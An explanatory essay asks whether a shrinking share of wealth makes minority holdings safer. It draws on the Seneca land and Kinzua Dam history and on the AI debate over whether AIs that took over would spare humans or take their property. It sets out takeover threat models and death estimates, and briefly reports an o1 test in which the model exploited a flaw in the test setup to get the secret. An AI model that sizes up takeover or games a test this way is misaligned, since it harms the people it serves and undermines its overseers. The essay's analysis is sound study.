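# Does a Shrinking Relative Stake Make Minority Holdings Safer or More Vulnerable?

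## What a shrinking relative stake is, and what taking it involves

A minority holding is land, wealth, shares or votes belonging to a group much smaller or weaker than the people around it. Such a holding can shrink to a tiny fraction of the total even if its owners lose nothing, because everyone else has grown richer. People disagree about whether this makes the owners safer or more vulnerable. One view is that the strong lose interest in holdings too small to be worth seizing. Another is that owners who have fallen far behind can no longer defend what they have. A third is that size matters little and safety depends mostly on the rules the strong keep among themselves. The question arises for native peoples, small shareholders and other minorities, and since late 2025 economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have debated it publicly.

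The Seneca Nation of western New York illustrates the arithmetic. In the *Treaty of Canandaigua* of 1794, the United States acknowledged the Senecas' land as their property and promised that it "will never claim the same". The Senecas later sold most of that land, including nearly 3.5 million acres in 1797. But they kept some tracts, including the Allegany Reservation, a narrow strip of roughly 30,000 acres along the Allegheny River.

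The economy around the strip kept growing. A historical table that the blog ecomonyblogtime (2016) copied from Wikipedia puts American output in 1794 at about $5 billion, adjusted for inflation. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), the official series, puts it at $4.2 trillion in 1964 and $23.3 trillion in 2024. The older table gives no base year for its prices, so the growth can only be estimated roughly, at several hundredfold by 1964 and well over a thousandfold by 2024. If the strip's yearly yield had stayed constant, its share of national output would now be less than a thousandth of its 1794 share.

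In the 1960s the government took a third of it. The Army Corps of Engineers finished Kinzua Dam in 1965 for almost $120 million, and its reservoir covered about 10,000 acres of Seneca land, according to American Heritage's *Cornplanter, Can You Swim?*, a magazine history written around 1968. The Senecas had already lost in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, in *Seneca Nation of Indians v. Brucker* (1958). Both sides agreed that the flooding would infringe the treaty and that Congress could authorize it anyway by eminent domain, the state's power to take property for public use. The judges considered only whether Congress had made its intention clear enough, and held that it had.

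One case proves little, and this one is hard to interpret. The engineers wanted a particular valley, not a share of the national wealth. The Senecas had also lost strategic importance as well as economic share. American Heritage points out that in 1794 the new republic urgently needed their friendship on its northwest frontier. The United States no longer needed it by the 1950s.

### Relative and absolute stakes

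A relative stake is a holding's share of the total, and an absolute stake is the holding's value. The relative stake falls whenever the total grows faster than the holding, so it can shrink even while the absolute stake grows.

A group that owns 10 units out of 1,000 has a 1% share. If its holding grows fivefold, to 50, while the total grows a thousandfold, to a million, the group is five times richer but its share falls to 0.005%, 1/200 of what it was. A smaller gap in growth rates also shrinks the share substantially over time. A holding that grows 2% a year in an economy growing 10% a year is worth 2.7 times as much after fifty years, but an initial 1% share falls to about 0.02%.

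Whether people care more about their absolute or relative stake depends on temperament as much as economics. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, would happily be a thousand times richer while others own galaxies. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, thinks human happiness depends on comparison, so abundance can leave people feeling worse off. For safety, the absolute stake is what the owners could lose, and if the group lives on its 50 units, losing them is ruin. The relative stake matters, if at all, to whoever might take the holding, since 50 units out of a million may hardly be worth collecting.

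### The AI scenario behind the present argument

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what happens to ownership after full automation, when machines can make the things people value without human labor. They argue that accumulation by the rich has tended to correct itself until now. Because machines and buildings need workers, adding more capital lowers its return and raises wages, and capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can replace workers, this correction no longer happens. Capital's share rises toward 100%, and the people who start rich, save most and invest for the long run grow richer relative to everyone else.

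They estimate this roughly with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after automation, the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich save at higher rates and earn higher returns, as they do now, inequality keeps rising.

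People's relative stake can shrink without their losing any property they already have. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the phrase "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which humans' relative share of wealth and influence falls without violence and without the loss of all their rights. The dispute is over whether a shrinking share makes a taking more likely.

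Trammell and Patel's scenario, however, assumes that the strongest parties will keep honoring everyone's claims. Zvi lists this among their unstated assumptions and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law in front of a superintelligence to showing the sea a crayoned card that reads "I OWN YOU". *On Owning Galaxies*, another reply, draws the same conclusion from history, arguing that property depends on force and that people who own a lot will probably lose it when someone else has much more power, as the Aztecs lost their gold. Thompson finds it odd that such a capable AI would remain subject to human control and the property law of 2025.

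Several writers have offered serious answers. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to *On Owning Galaxies*, suggests that an AI which follows its developer's written specification could leave the existing order in place, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks AIs that own property would have reason to keep the system going. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, address the worry that citizens whose labor is worth little could not count on the state's support for long. They reply that essentially every developed country already maintains large transfers to elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value. Other economists leave the problem out of their models. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, state their conclusions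 for a world in which the AI is "human-aligned".

Critics most often attack the example of a property claim to a galaxy, which is an enormous holding. A fall in relative stake is more relevant to a modest house in Kansas City, and whether a powerful AI would also want the house is a separate question.

### Three routes to a smaller share

An owner's relative stake can shrink without any loss of property if total wealth grows faster than the owner's. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary households' relative stakes to shrink sharply in this way. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house isn't used to produce computers, robots or energy. The fastest-growing firms are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

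Dilution happens when someone creates new claims on the same thing and gives or sells them to others. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $10 each and a small investor owns 100 of them, a 10% stake worth $1,000. The company then sells 9,000 new shares to other people. If it sells them at $10 each, it receives $90,000, and the investor's stake falls to 1% but is still worth $1,000. If it sells them at $1 each, it receives only $9,000, so the whole company is worth $19,000 and the investor's 1% is worth $190. The investor ends up with 1% in both cases, but in the second the buyers gain $810 at the investor's expense. Votes are also diluted when the electorate grows.

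A holding can also wear away through sales, bad leases, fixed payments or overspending. Railroads and settlers built the city of Salamanca on leased Seneca land. Congress confirmed the leases in 1875 and in 1890 allowed renewals of up to 99 years, according to the findings in *25 USC 1774*. American Heritage reports that in the late 1960s the whole city of some 9,000 people paid about $16,000 a year in rent, less than two dollars per person. The Senecas still had title to the land, but most of its value went to other people. They brought a claim over improper lease fees in 1952 and settled in 1977 for $600,000, which covered the years from 1870 to 1946 and came to under $8,000 a year.

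The wearing away of a stake is hard to distinguish from taking because consent comes in degrees. In the 1790s, the Seneca leader Cornplanter defended his land sales by saying, "If we do not sell the land, the whites will take it anyway." A sale made under that threat is only formally voluntary. Trammell and Patel describe how a family could also lose its stake without anyone coercing it. If it squanders its capital after full automation, neither the family nor its heirs will have wages from which to rebuild.

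### Share of wealth and share of population

A group can be a minority by headcount or by holdings. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of households, a minority by headcount, owned 54% of American public stock in 2023. The bottom half, a minority by holdings, owned 1%. The average household in the top group therefore held about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half.

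Zvi remarks that expropriation has been common where an otherwise powerless group held a large percentage of the wealth. If he is right, the victims in those cases were few, weak and rich, and their large share of property made them attractive targets. Their history is a poor guide to a group whose share of property has become very small. It does show that having few members doesn't protect a group, so anyone who claims that small groups are safe needs to specify whether they mean small in membership or in share of property.

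### What counts as taking, and what "safer" means

Taking means depriving an owner of a holding without consent, whether by force, law, taxation or forced sale, and with or without payment. American constitutional law defines it more narrowly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed one-time 50% "tax" on AI firms, payable in stock, would be an expropriation and not a tax. It cited *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking where New York had required a building's owner to give up a small piece of roof for a cable box, so under that law a taking is not excused just because it is small. Zvi goes further and counts heavy wealth taxation as the "nice" way of not respecting private property. The broad definition suits the question here because a tax and an expropriation both leave the owner poorer, but almost no holding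 is completely safe from taking under it.

How safe a holding is depends on three things: the chance of a taking over some period, the fraction of the holding lost if it happens, and the payment received. One can rise while another falls. For example, a group with a 10% chance of losing 3% of its land has an expected loss of 0.3%, before any payment. A group with a 1% chance of losing all its land is a tenth as likely to suffer a taking, but its expected loss before payment is higher, at 1%.

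Dams have flooded very different fractions of tribal reservations. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2026) reported that a 2023 study by Heather Randell and Andrew Curley found that 424 dams had flooded at least 1.13 million acres of tribal land. The water covered 3% of a reservation on average, but nearly a third at Kinzua. American Heritage described the flooded acres at Kinzua as the Senecas' only habitable land there, so acreage understates the loss.

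Congress awarded the Senecas $15 million in 1964, about an eighth of the cost of the dam. Only $3 million of this was for land, improvements, wildlife and relocation, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1967). The other $12 million paid for a rehabilitation program. The same law required a plan for ending federal supervision of the nation's property and affairs, which the tribal council opposed. The Seneca Nation's *Public Notice* on reclaiming the area says that the government seized a flowage easement, a right to put water on the land, so the Senecas kept title to land they could no longer use.

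### The basic condition

Call the party strong enough to take a holding if it chooses the dominant agent. It may be a person, a group, a state or an AI. If it is purely self-interested, it takes when

*q* × *G* > *C*

where *G* is what the holding is worth to the agent, *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and *C* is the cost of taking. The cost covers everything the agent gives up: effort, damage, any payment, lost trade and later distrust. Assadi puts the same calculation in words for an AI that wants nothing but paperclips. It would like to own the world, but it would still compare the paperclips it could expect from revolt with those it could buy by working and investing, adjusted for risk. An agent that cares about the owners, or about keeping its word, has further reasons to hold back. One in the grip of an ideology may take at a loss.

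The dispute over shrinking stakes is about how the two sides of this inequality, the gain from taking a holding and the cost of taking it, change as the share falls. Optimists argue that the gain shrinks, or at least matters less to an agent that already has nearly everything. Pessimists argue that the cost falls faster, because the owners can no longer resist. But if most of the cost comes from breaking a rule that the strong rely on among themselves, it may hardly depend on the size of the holding.

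Suppose success is certain, the prize is worth 100 to the agent, and taking it costs 120. The agent leaves it alone. Now let the owners' share fall until the prize is worth only 10. If the cost has dropped to 40, the holding is safer than before, since taking it would cost four times what it brings in. If the cost has dropped to 5, the agent takes the holding, even though the prize is worth a tenth of what it was.

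## The case that a negligible holding is safe

The intuition that a tiny holding isn't worth seizing combines three claims: the gain would be trivial to a very rich agent, the agent has better uses for its effort, and even very slight goodwill toward the owners outweighs a trivial gain. Any of these could be true without the others.

In the condition *q* × *G* > *C*, a trivial prize lowers *G*. *C* rises if the agent has better uses for its effort or feels goodwill toward the owners, however weak the owners are. Suppose a holding is worth 10 to an agent and taking it would cost 5. The agent would take it, but not if it also valued the owners' keeping it at 6, because the total cost would then be 11.

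Writers on AI have developed this argument in the most detail, for a case where the owners have no power to resist. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their builders' intentions. Humans are left with Earth and their own lives, and the AIs can have everything else within reach.

### How small the prize is

In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. Nearly everything an advanced civilization could use lies in space, so Earth's own matter would add little. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Keeping Earth livable would put off the AI's expansion into space by perhaps a month, and in that time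 the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of reach.

Ryan Greenblatt made similar estimates in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of long-run resources and would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software might take only a trillionth.

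Even these tiny fractions amount to large quantities. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that Earth's descendants could reach about 4 billion galaxies. A billionth of that is four galaxies, and a trillionth is still some 400 million stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. An agent that valued every star equally would give up Earth for 400 million stars unless something else held it back. A holding's small relative size therefore protects its owners only if extra wealth means less to an agent that already has a lot, or if the agent has some other reason not to take the holding.

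### Better uses for the effort

A negligible holding may be safe because the agent is busy. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a powerful AI with goals unlike ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or pay them "no attention whatsoever". Its historical evidence is that species and human groups with conflicting goals have often settled into non-catastrophic arrangements. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect different odds with AI.

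But being ignored only helps owners whose holding isn't in the way. Greenblatt expects that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. People would then die unless the AIs made an effort to spare them, so AIs that ignored them would be dangerous.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* has a better version of the argument. It attributes the mistreatment of factory-farmed animals, and the historical mistreatment of conquered populations and lower classes, to people extracting something from them. A technologically mature AI would have nothing to extract from humans. The species that people now drive toward extinction are mostly those that are hard to preserve, and humans would become easier to preserve as the AI grew stronger. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could make serious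 trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

If this is right, weakness protects an owner, since nobody needs to strike first at someone who can do no harm. The essay therefore places most of the remaining danger in the transition, when AIs are strong but not yet overwhelmingly so. Its whole argument assumes that the AIs care at least slightly about human welfare.

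### Very slight goodwill

Christiano argues that even very slight regard could be enough. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping any weak agents that exist get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth, and that people kill cows only when it meaningfully helps them get something else. An AI might need to spend only about a trillionth of its resources to leave humans alive. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

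Christiano was replying to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect an AI to care so little about people that it would simply use their atoms. He argues that anyone confident of this must also be confident that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he sees no good grounds for that. Minds tend to have messy preferences with many parts, and the more parts there are, the more likely it is that a trillionth of them favor the weak. Such a slight trait barely affects how well its owner does, so evolution and training put little pressure on it to disappear. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and reward them for seeming kind.

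The argument's obvious weakness is that humans are the only example of a smart mind anyone has observed. Christiano answers that this one example is still better evidence than guesses about what minds in general are like. He concedes that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability would eventually stop being kind. Soares grants that a trillionth spent in precisely the right way could give people a good future, but he doubts that an AI would spend it that way.

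An AI with no goodwill toward people might still spare them because someone else would reward it for doing so. It might later meet aliens who care about humans, or it might act on a guess about what distant civilizations would do in return. Christiano thinks reasons of this sort matter more than kindness, and Greenblatt tentatively gives trade 60% of the credit and kindness 40%. Both possibilities are very speculative, and the second is a strange basis for anyone's security. But they show that owners could be safe even if the dominant agent doesn't care about them, provided a third party does.

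### How much risk remains

Neither man concludes that humans would be safe. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. In separate guesses from 2023, he put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, but warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit.

He thinks the most likely cause of death is conflict among the AIs. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it can win one of them a much larger share of the total. Resources that would be trivial to the eventual winner can therefore be decisive during the conflict. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people to take over, or carry out threats to make others back down. Some AIs might dislike people or want to turn Earth into a data center, and such preferences could be much stronger than a trillionth.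 Sparing people could also set an AI back more than expected, for instance if it is in a hurry.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail to save humans from industrial expansion. This leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. It could fail because the AI is impatient, because rival AIs are racing and any that slowed down would fall behind, or because nobody gets around to acting on it. He observes that human organizations "basically never do a good job" with priorities that are extremely small, need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He also counts deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill, which a small motive would do little to prevent. If AIs take over, he estimates that about 50% of people die in expectation,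 with a 25% chance of extinction.

He later became a little less optimistic. In a follow-up discussion he gave only a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, puts expected deaths given a takeover at about 89%. Levin doubts that people would let the oceans boil without fighting back. The AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat, so he expects either few deaths or nearly total ones. He also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh costs at all, since current systems that defy people have, he says, usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. If a rogue AI would not compare gains with costs, the small size of the prize would offer little protection.

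The agreement between Christiano and Greenblatt on 50% is weaker evidence than it looks, because both are guessing and Greenblatt, who describes his notes as "pretty low-effort", was drawing on the same discussion. The calculations of how much an AI would give up by sparing people seem more solid than the estimates of whether it would choose to do so.

### Large holdings in weak hands

If owners are safe because their holding is too small to be worth taking, owners of a large holding should be in danger. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this worry on Econlib (2016) about *The Age of Em*, in which his colleague Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by "ems", copies of human minds that run on computers and work far faster than people. Caplan pointed out that ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would hold most of the wealth yet contribute nothing to the economy. He thought that ems with human-like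 psychology would probably do terrible things to the humans.

Hanson had thought it reasonable to hope that humans would live on as the retirees of the new world, because the ems would share humans' legal and financial systems. Caplan replied in a second post on Econlib that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40%. That figure corresponds to about 100 generations, and at the same rate the chance over two years would be 64%. Caplan expected the risk per generation to rise as ems developed a separate identity and lost touch with humans. Hanson replied that he was offering a hope with few guarantees, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two his book describes.

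By the same arithmetic, a small holding must greatly reduce the risk per generation to be safe over a human year. Suppose that owning a hundredth as much cut that risk to a hundredth, or 0.005%. The chance of expropriation over a human year would then be about 0.5%. If a smaller holding only halved the risk per generation, the yearly chance would still be over 20%.

Caplan's case doesn't isolate the effect of wealth, however, because his humans are also few, idle and socially distant from the ems. People with a tiny holding could be all of those things too. He also limited the warning to AIs with human-like minds, and expected humans to stay in charge if the AIs were more like robots. Still, his objection is compatible with the argument that uselessness protects the weak. The strong have no reason to exploit the labor of owners who contribute nothing, but they have a very good reason to take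 those owners' property if they are rich.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who objected to Trammell and Patel's assumptions, made a similar prediction in January 2026. If humans with no power don't lose their wealth fast enough, he expects AIs to coordinate to take it while still respecting one another's property. On this view, the risk depends on the gap between what humans own and what they could keep in a fight. That gap is 55 percentage points if humans own 60% of all wealth and could keep only 5%, but one point if they own 1% and could keep none, even though they are weaker in the second case.

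Even if a negligible holding is safe, humans may be vulnerable while their share shrinks to that size. They own practically everything today, and if their power falls faster than their wealth, they will be rich and helpless for a period before they own almost nothing.

### What the view must assume

The argument from goodwill assumes that the agent cares in proportion to its wealth. One rich man might give a thousandth of his income to a donkey sanctuary, whatever his income is. Another might like the donkeys to live but be unwilling to pay five dollars for it. Both care slightly, but only the first gives more as he grows richer, and only an AI like him would give up four galaxies for Earth. Greenblatt accepts this and says he is predicting proportional caring. Critics think an advanced AI is unlikely to have this trait.

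The agent must also have few other claims on its generosity. If a million causes each needed a billionth of its resources, as humanity would, supporting them all would take a thousandth. And the agent must have no special need for the holding. Earth is a small part of the universe, but an AI's industry would start there, so an AI might want it as the dam's engineers wanted the Senecas' valley.

Goodwill toward the owners protects their holding only if it extends to what they own, because an AI could keep them alive and still destroy their property. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans and destroyed the biosphere. If it was willing to use a hundred-billionth of its resources, it could scan everyone's brain but perhaps not leave them the planet.

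Finally, the goodwill has to last. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* relies on AIs being competent enough to prevent their values from drifting, even in distant descendants. One commenter on the essay called the balance very fragile, arguing that humans would go extinct, quickly or slowly, if their value to the AIs fell slightly relative to other uses of the same resources.

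## The case that a small holding is easier to take

In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never resist mistreatment or retaliate. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently. But people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could have no property that their masters had to respect. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote.

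Hume's reason is that rules of property exist only because they are useful. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother to divide it up, just as nobody divides up the air. After a shipwreck, people grab whatever will keep them alive, no matter who owned it. In ordinary life, which falls between these extremes, goods are scarce but work produces more of them, and selfish people can learn that they all do better by leaving one another's things alone. That lesson applies only where victims can cause trouble. People who rob creatures that can't hit back suffer no inconvenience, so they would gain nothing from a rule against it. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, notes that the creatures could still obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their position. But they would neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

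Hume's reasoning does not depend on the size of the holding. A helpless creature is equally insecure whether it has a palace or a bowl. In the condition *q* × *G* > *C*, helplessness raises *q* to 1 and lowers *C* to only the effort of collecting the goods, so even a tiny holding can be worth taking.

Hume thought that humans stand in this position toward animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine they were in the same position there, and that they then abandoned humanity as well as justice. If he was right, the weak can't count even on the gentle treatment he thought they deserved.

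### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who say that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. If an AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell around the Sun that captures all its light, it would have to leave a hole to keep Earth habitable.

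The cost of the hole is easy to work out. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance, it has spread over a sphere of that radius, and Earth intercepts a disc of it. The fraction is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

where *R* is Earth's radius, about 6.4 million meters, and *d* is its distance from the Sun, about 150 billion meters. This comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, and he won't. As Yudkowsky puts it, he could spend the money on anything "if he wanted to", and it is the wanting that matters, not the $170 billion.

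One commenter pointed out that the AI would also have the rest of the reachable universe, which would make Earth's share smaller again by a factor of roughly 10²⁰. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, because an agent that gains nothing from people having sunlight won't leave it to them if doing so means any loss at all. If an agent did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

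Offering to trade may not protect people's access to sunlight if an AI can simply take it. Economists have long known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive country five hours in 50. But those savings are relative to not trading, and a stronger party may also be able to take what it wants. Suppose people could use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth $50 to the AI, but had to keep $20 worth to stay alive. Trade would bring the AI at most $30. If it could get $77 worth of use from the same sunlight, it would do better by taking the sunlight unless doing so cost more than $47. Yudkowsky's historical examples are horses, which people sent to glue factories once they had cars, and Native Americans, whose labor wasn't necessarily worth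 more to Europeans than their land.

### Refusing a gift and taking property

Arnault is an awkward example because, as commenters noted, he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky answers that a rich man chooses his own causes. Arnault's fortune contains about 2.2 billion sums of $77, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things to spend $77 on, so even if he spent the money at random he would probably miss any particular one. Another commenter thought Arnault might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction, and that humanity would be asking for only one Earth.

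A more serious objection is that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. The closer comparison is whether Arnault would take $77 from a stranger's wallet if he could get away with it, and he probably wouldn't. An agent that cared only about its total wealth would see no difference between giving away $77 and leaving $77 in the wallet, since either choice leaves it with $77 less than it could have had. People do see a difference, because a thief risks punishment and distrust, and most people would be ashamed to steal, while refusing to give money away doesn't have the same consequences.

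The analogy shows that a small *G* isn't enough to make the strong generous, but it leaves open whether *C* is even smaller. A commenter who expects AIs to trade with people made this point with Costa Rica, which the United States could easily occupy but has no reason to if the gain is smaller than even a small cost. Another commenter replied that an AI with sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at a cost of approximately zero, and that the gain wouldn't be trivial, since extra energy early on would speed up the AI's expansion into space. Both commenters are comparing very small numbers that nobody has measured.

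Sunlight is also an unusual holding because people can lose it without anyone touching their property. An AI could leave every house and field on Earth alone but build a shell around the Sun with no gap to let light reach Earth. It might regard this as declining to do a favor, but everyone would freeze. Owners with a small share of the total are especially exposed to this kind of loss because more of what they depend on belongs to someone else. A farmer who owns one field in a valley, rather than the whole valley, needs the neighbors to let the stream's water through.

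### Kindness without ownership

Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs that don't care about people at all, so it doesn't address Christiano's view that even very slight kindness could save people. Soares's main objection to that view is that an agent can satisfy a slight wish to help the weak in a great many ways, most of which leave the weak badly off.

An AI might, for example, grant people's wishes literally, so that only the most careful wishers came out alive and well. It might act on what people say they want, on what their behavior suggests they want, or on opinions they haven't thought through. Soares asks whether, for such an AI, satisfying a baby's preferences would include letting the baby grow up.

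Soares also doubts that humans are kind in the way Christiano needs. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead turn them into wiser creatures who understood friendship, because he would like that better. The fish lose out even though the amount is tiny, because he prefers another use for the money, which he still sees as helping fish.

Christiano replied that ordinary people don't behave like this. If they were trying to help some creatures and the creatures plainly hated the proposed help, they would try something else, and they would certainly notice if the creatures objected to being killed. This moved Soares slightly toward thinking that an AI with random drives might keep people around and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them.

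Neither outcome is much comfort to an owner. A kind guardian acts on their own view of a ward's welfare, and may well decide that the ward would be better off without the property, as parents often do with small children. Even if slight kindness works as Christiano hopes, it could therefore leave people in the position of Hume's creatures, who are treated gently but have no right to own anything.

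Even an agent determined to respect the property of much weaker minds might find it hard to do. One of Yudkowsky's commenters asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs. Nobody could confirm that a dog had understood a sale, and the dogs would soon lose everything to fraud. The commenter suggested accepting that people would lose their property in the same way and giving them a basic income, so that their mistakes didn't ruin them permanently. People would then live on an allowance conceded by others rather than on a holding of their own.

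### From a falling share to losing the state

Hume's creatures are weak by nature, so his argument doesn't explain why a shrinking share would make anyone weak. By January 2026, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, had supplied the missing steps in a reply to Trammell and Patel, who describe a future in which the heirs of today's investors own galaxies. In Kulveit's sequence, humans first lose nearly all their share of capital. They then lose their share of useful force, presumably because machines do the fighting and others own the machines. After that, they can no longer use threats as leverage, and without leverage they lose control over the state.

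Losing the state matters to owners because their ownership depends on it. In his essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit observes that a property right often amounts to a row in a database run by the state or a company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) The right holds only while the state has the force to back it, can monitor what people do, and is willing to enforce it independently. States can also change who owns what, as colonial and communist governments have done.

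The weakest step in Kulveit's sequence is the one from capital to leverage. Most people own very little capital today but still have some leverage over their governments, which need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nurses can strike whether or not they own shares. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* therefore emphasizes labor, arguing that once AI can replace it, society has less incentive to care about humans, and those who already have power become more effective and more entrenched. On this account, a group whose share of wealth falls while others still need its work is in much less danger than the sequence suggests. The Senecas' loss of strategic importance before the dam fits this account.

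A large share might not help much either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans could start out owning the capital and still, by default, lose control of a competitive AI economy. If so, a falling share would result from lost control as much as cause it.

Another difficulty for this argument is that unarmed people own a great deal of property now. In *What Is to Be Done?*, part of his book *The State*, the political theorist Anthony de Jasay calls it an anomaly that other people hold economic power where the state has a monopoly of armed force, and wonders why "the gun has not yet confiscated the money". He adds that such arrangements are by no means the historical norm. Hundreds of millions of people own houses they couldn't defend against an army, so something besides their own force must be protecting them. A pessimist can still conclude that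 private property is a recent exception and won't last, but Kulveit's sequence is alarming only if that other protection also disappears.

### How weak, and against whom

A shrinking share alone does not make a holding more profitable to take, though pessimists say the expense of taking it falls faster than the gain. Suppose a group spends a tenth of its holding on guards, and an attacker must spend ten times as much as the group to be sure of winning. When the group owns 10 units out of 1,000, it spends 1 and the attacker spends 10. When it owns 50 out of a million, it spends 5 and the attacker spends 50. The attacker spends exactly what it gains in both cases, though the group's share is far smaller in the second. The owners are worse off only if the attacker's growing wealth also buys better weapons or planning, so that each unit of force achieves more. That is very likely if the attacker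 is a superintelligence, but much less certain if it is a neighbor who has only grown richer.

Someone strong must also want the holding. Yudkowsky admits that he is assuming at least one AI will try to use all the sunlight, and he argues that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because those are more profitable. He says a company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody would consider it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 hacking test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret. Commenters offered counterexamples such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. It often gave away points late in games it was sure to win, because its developers had trained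 it to win regardless of the margin.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when there are many strong agents. If 100 of them each had an independent 1% chance of taking a holding, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. An owner is therefore still at risk from the greediest agents even if most would leave the holding alone. However, this calculation assumes that the other agents would not intervene.

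Hume thought that men everywhere were strong enough, when united, to keep women from owning anything, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and gain a share in the rights of society. He was too optimistic, since English law gave husbands control of most of their wives' property until late in the nineteenth century. But men who disagree can't use their combined strength, so people who could never defend their own possessions may keep them because some of the strong would object to others taking them.

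## The case that shared rules protect holdings of any size

In 2009, Robin Hanson compared living among highly capable robots to moving abroad. People who had to leave their country, he argued, would want a place where they could prosper without fearing for their lives or property. They wouldn't look for a country whose inhabitants were weak and stupid, or choose one by comparing answers to surveys about values. Retirees would care less about whether anyone there wanted their skills, but they would still want protection from thieves.

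Hanson was answering AI specialists who thought it very important to give robots the right values. He thought law mattered more. He later hoped that humans would live on as retirees among the ems, and he already expressed a similar hope here, provided that robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves.

A retiree's savings are a negligible part of the host country's wealth, and the retiree couldn't defend them by force. They are safe because local people rely on the same banks and courts. In the condition *q* × *G* > *C*, most of *C* is the damage that seizing the holdings would do to a system the strong also need, so *C* doesn't fall just because the owners are weak. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because a retiree who chose the wrong country can usually leave.

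### Law as a promise to side with the victim

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first doubted Hanson. She expected laws to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people. She changed her mind somewhat after noticing that people usually reason about one powerful AI dealing with one person, then assume the conclusion holds for many of each.

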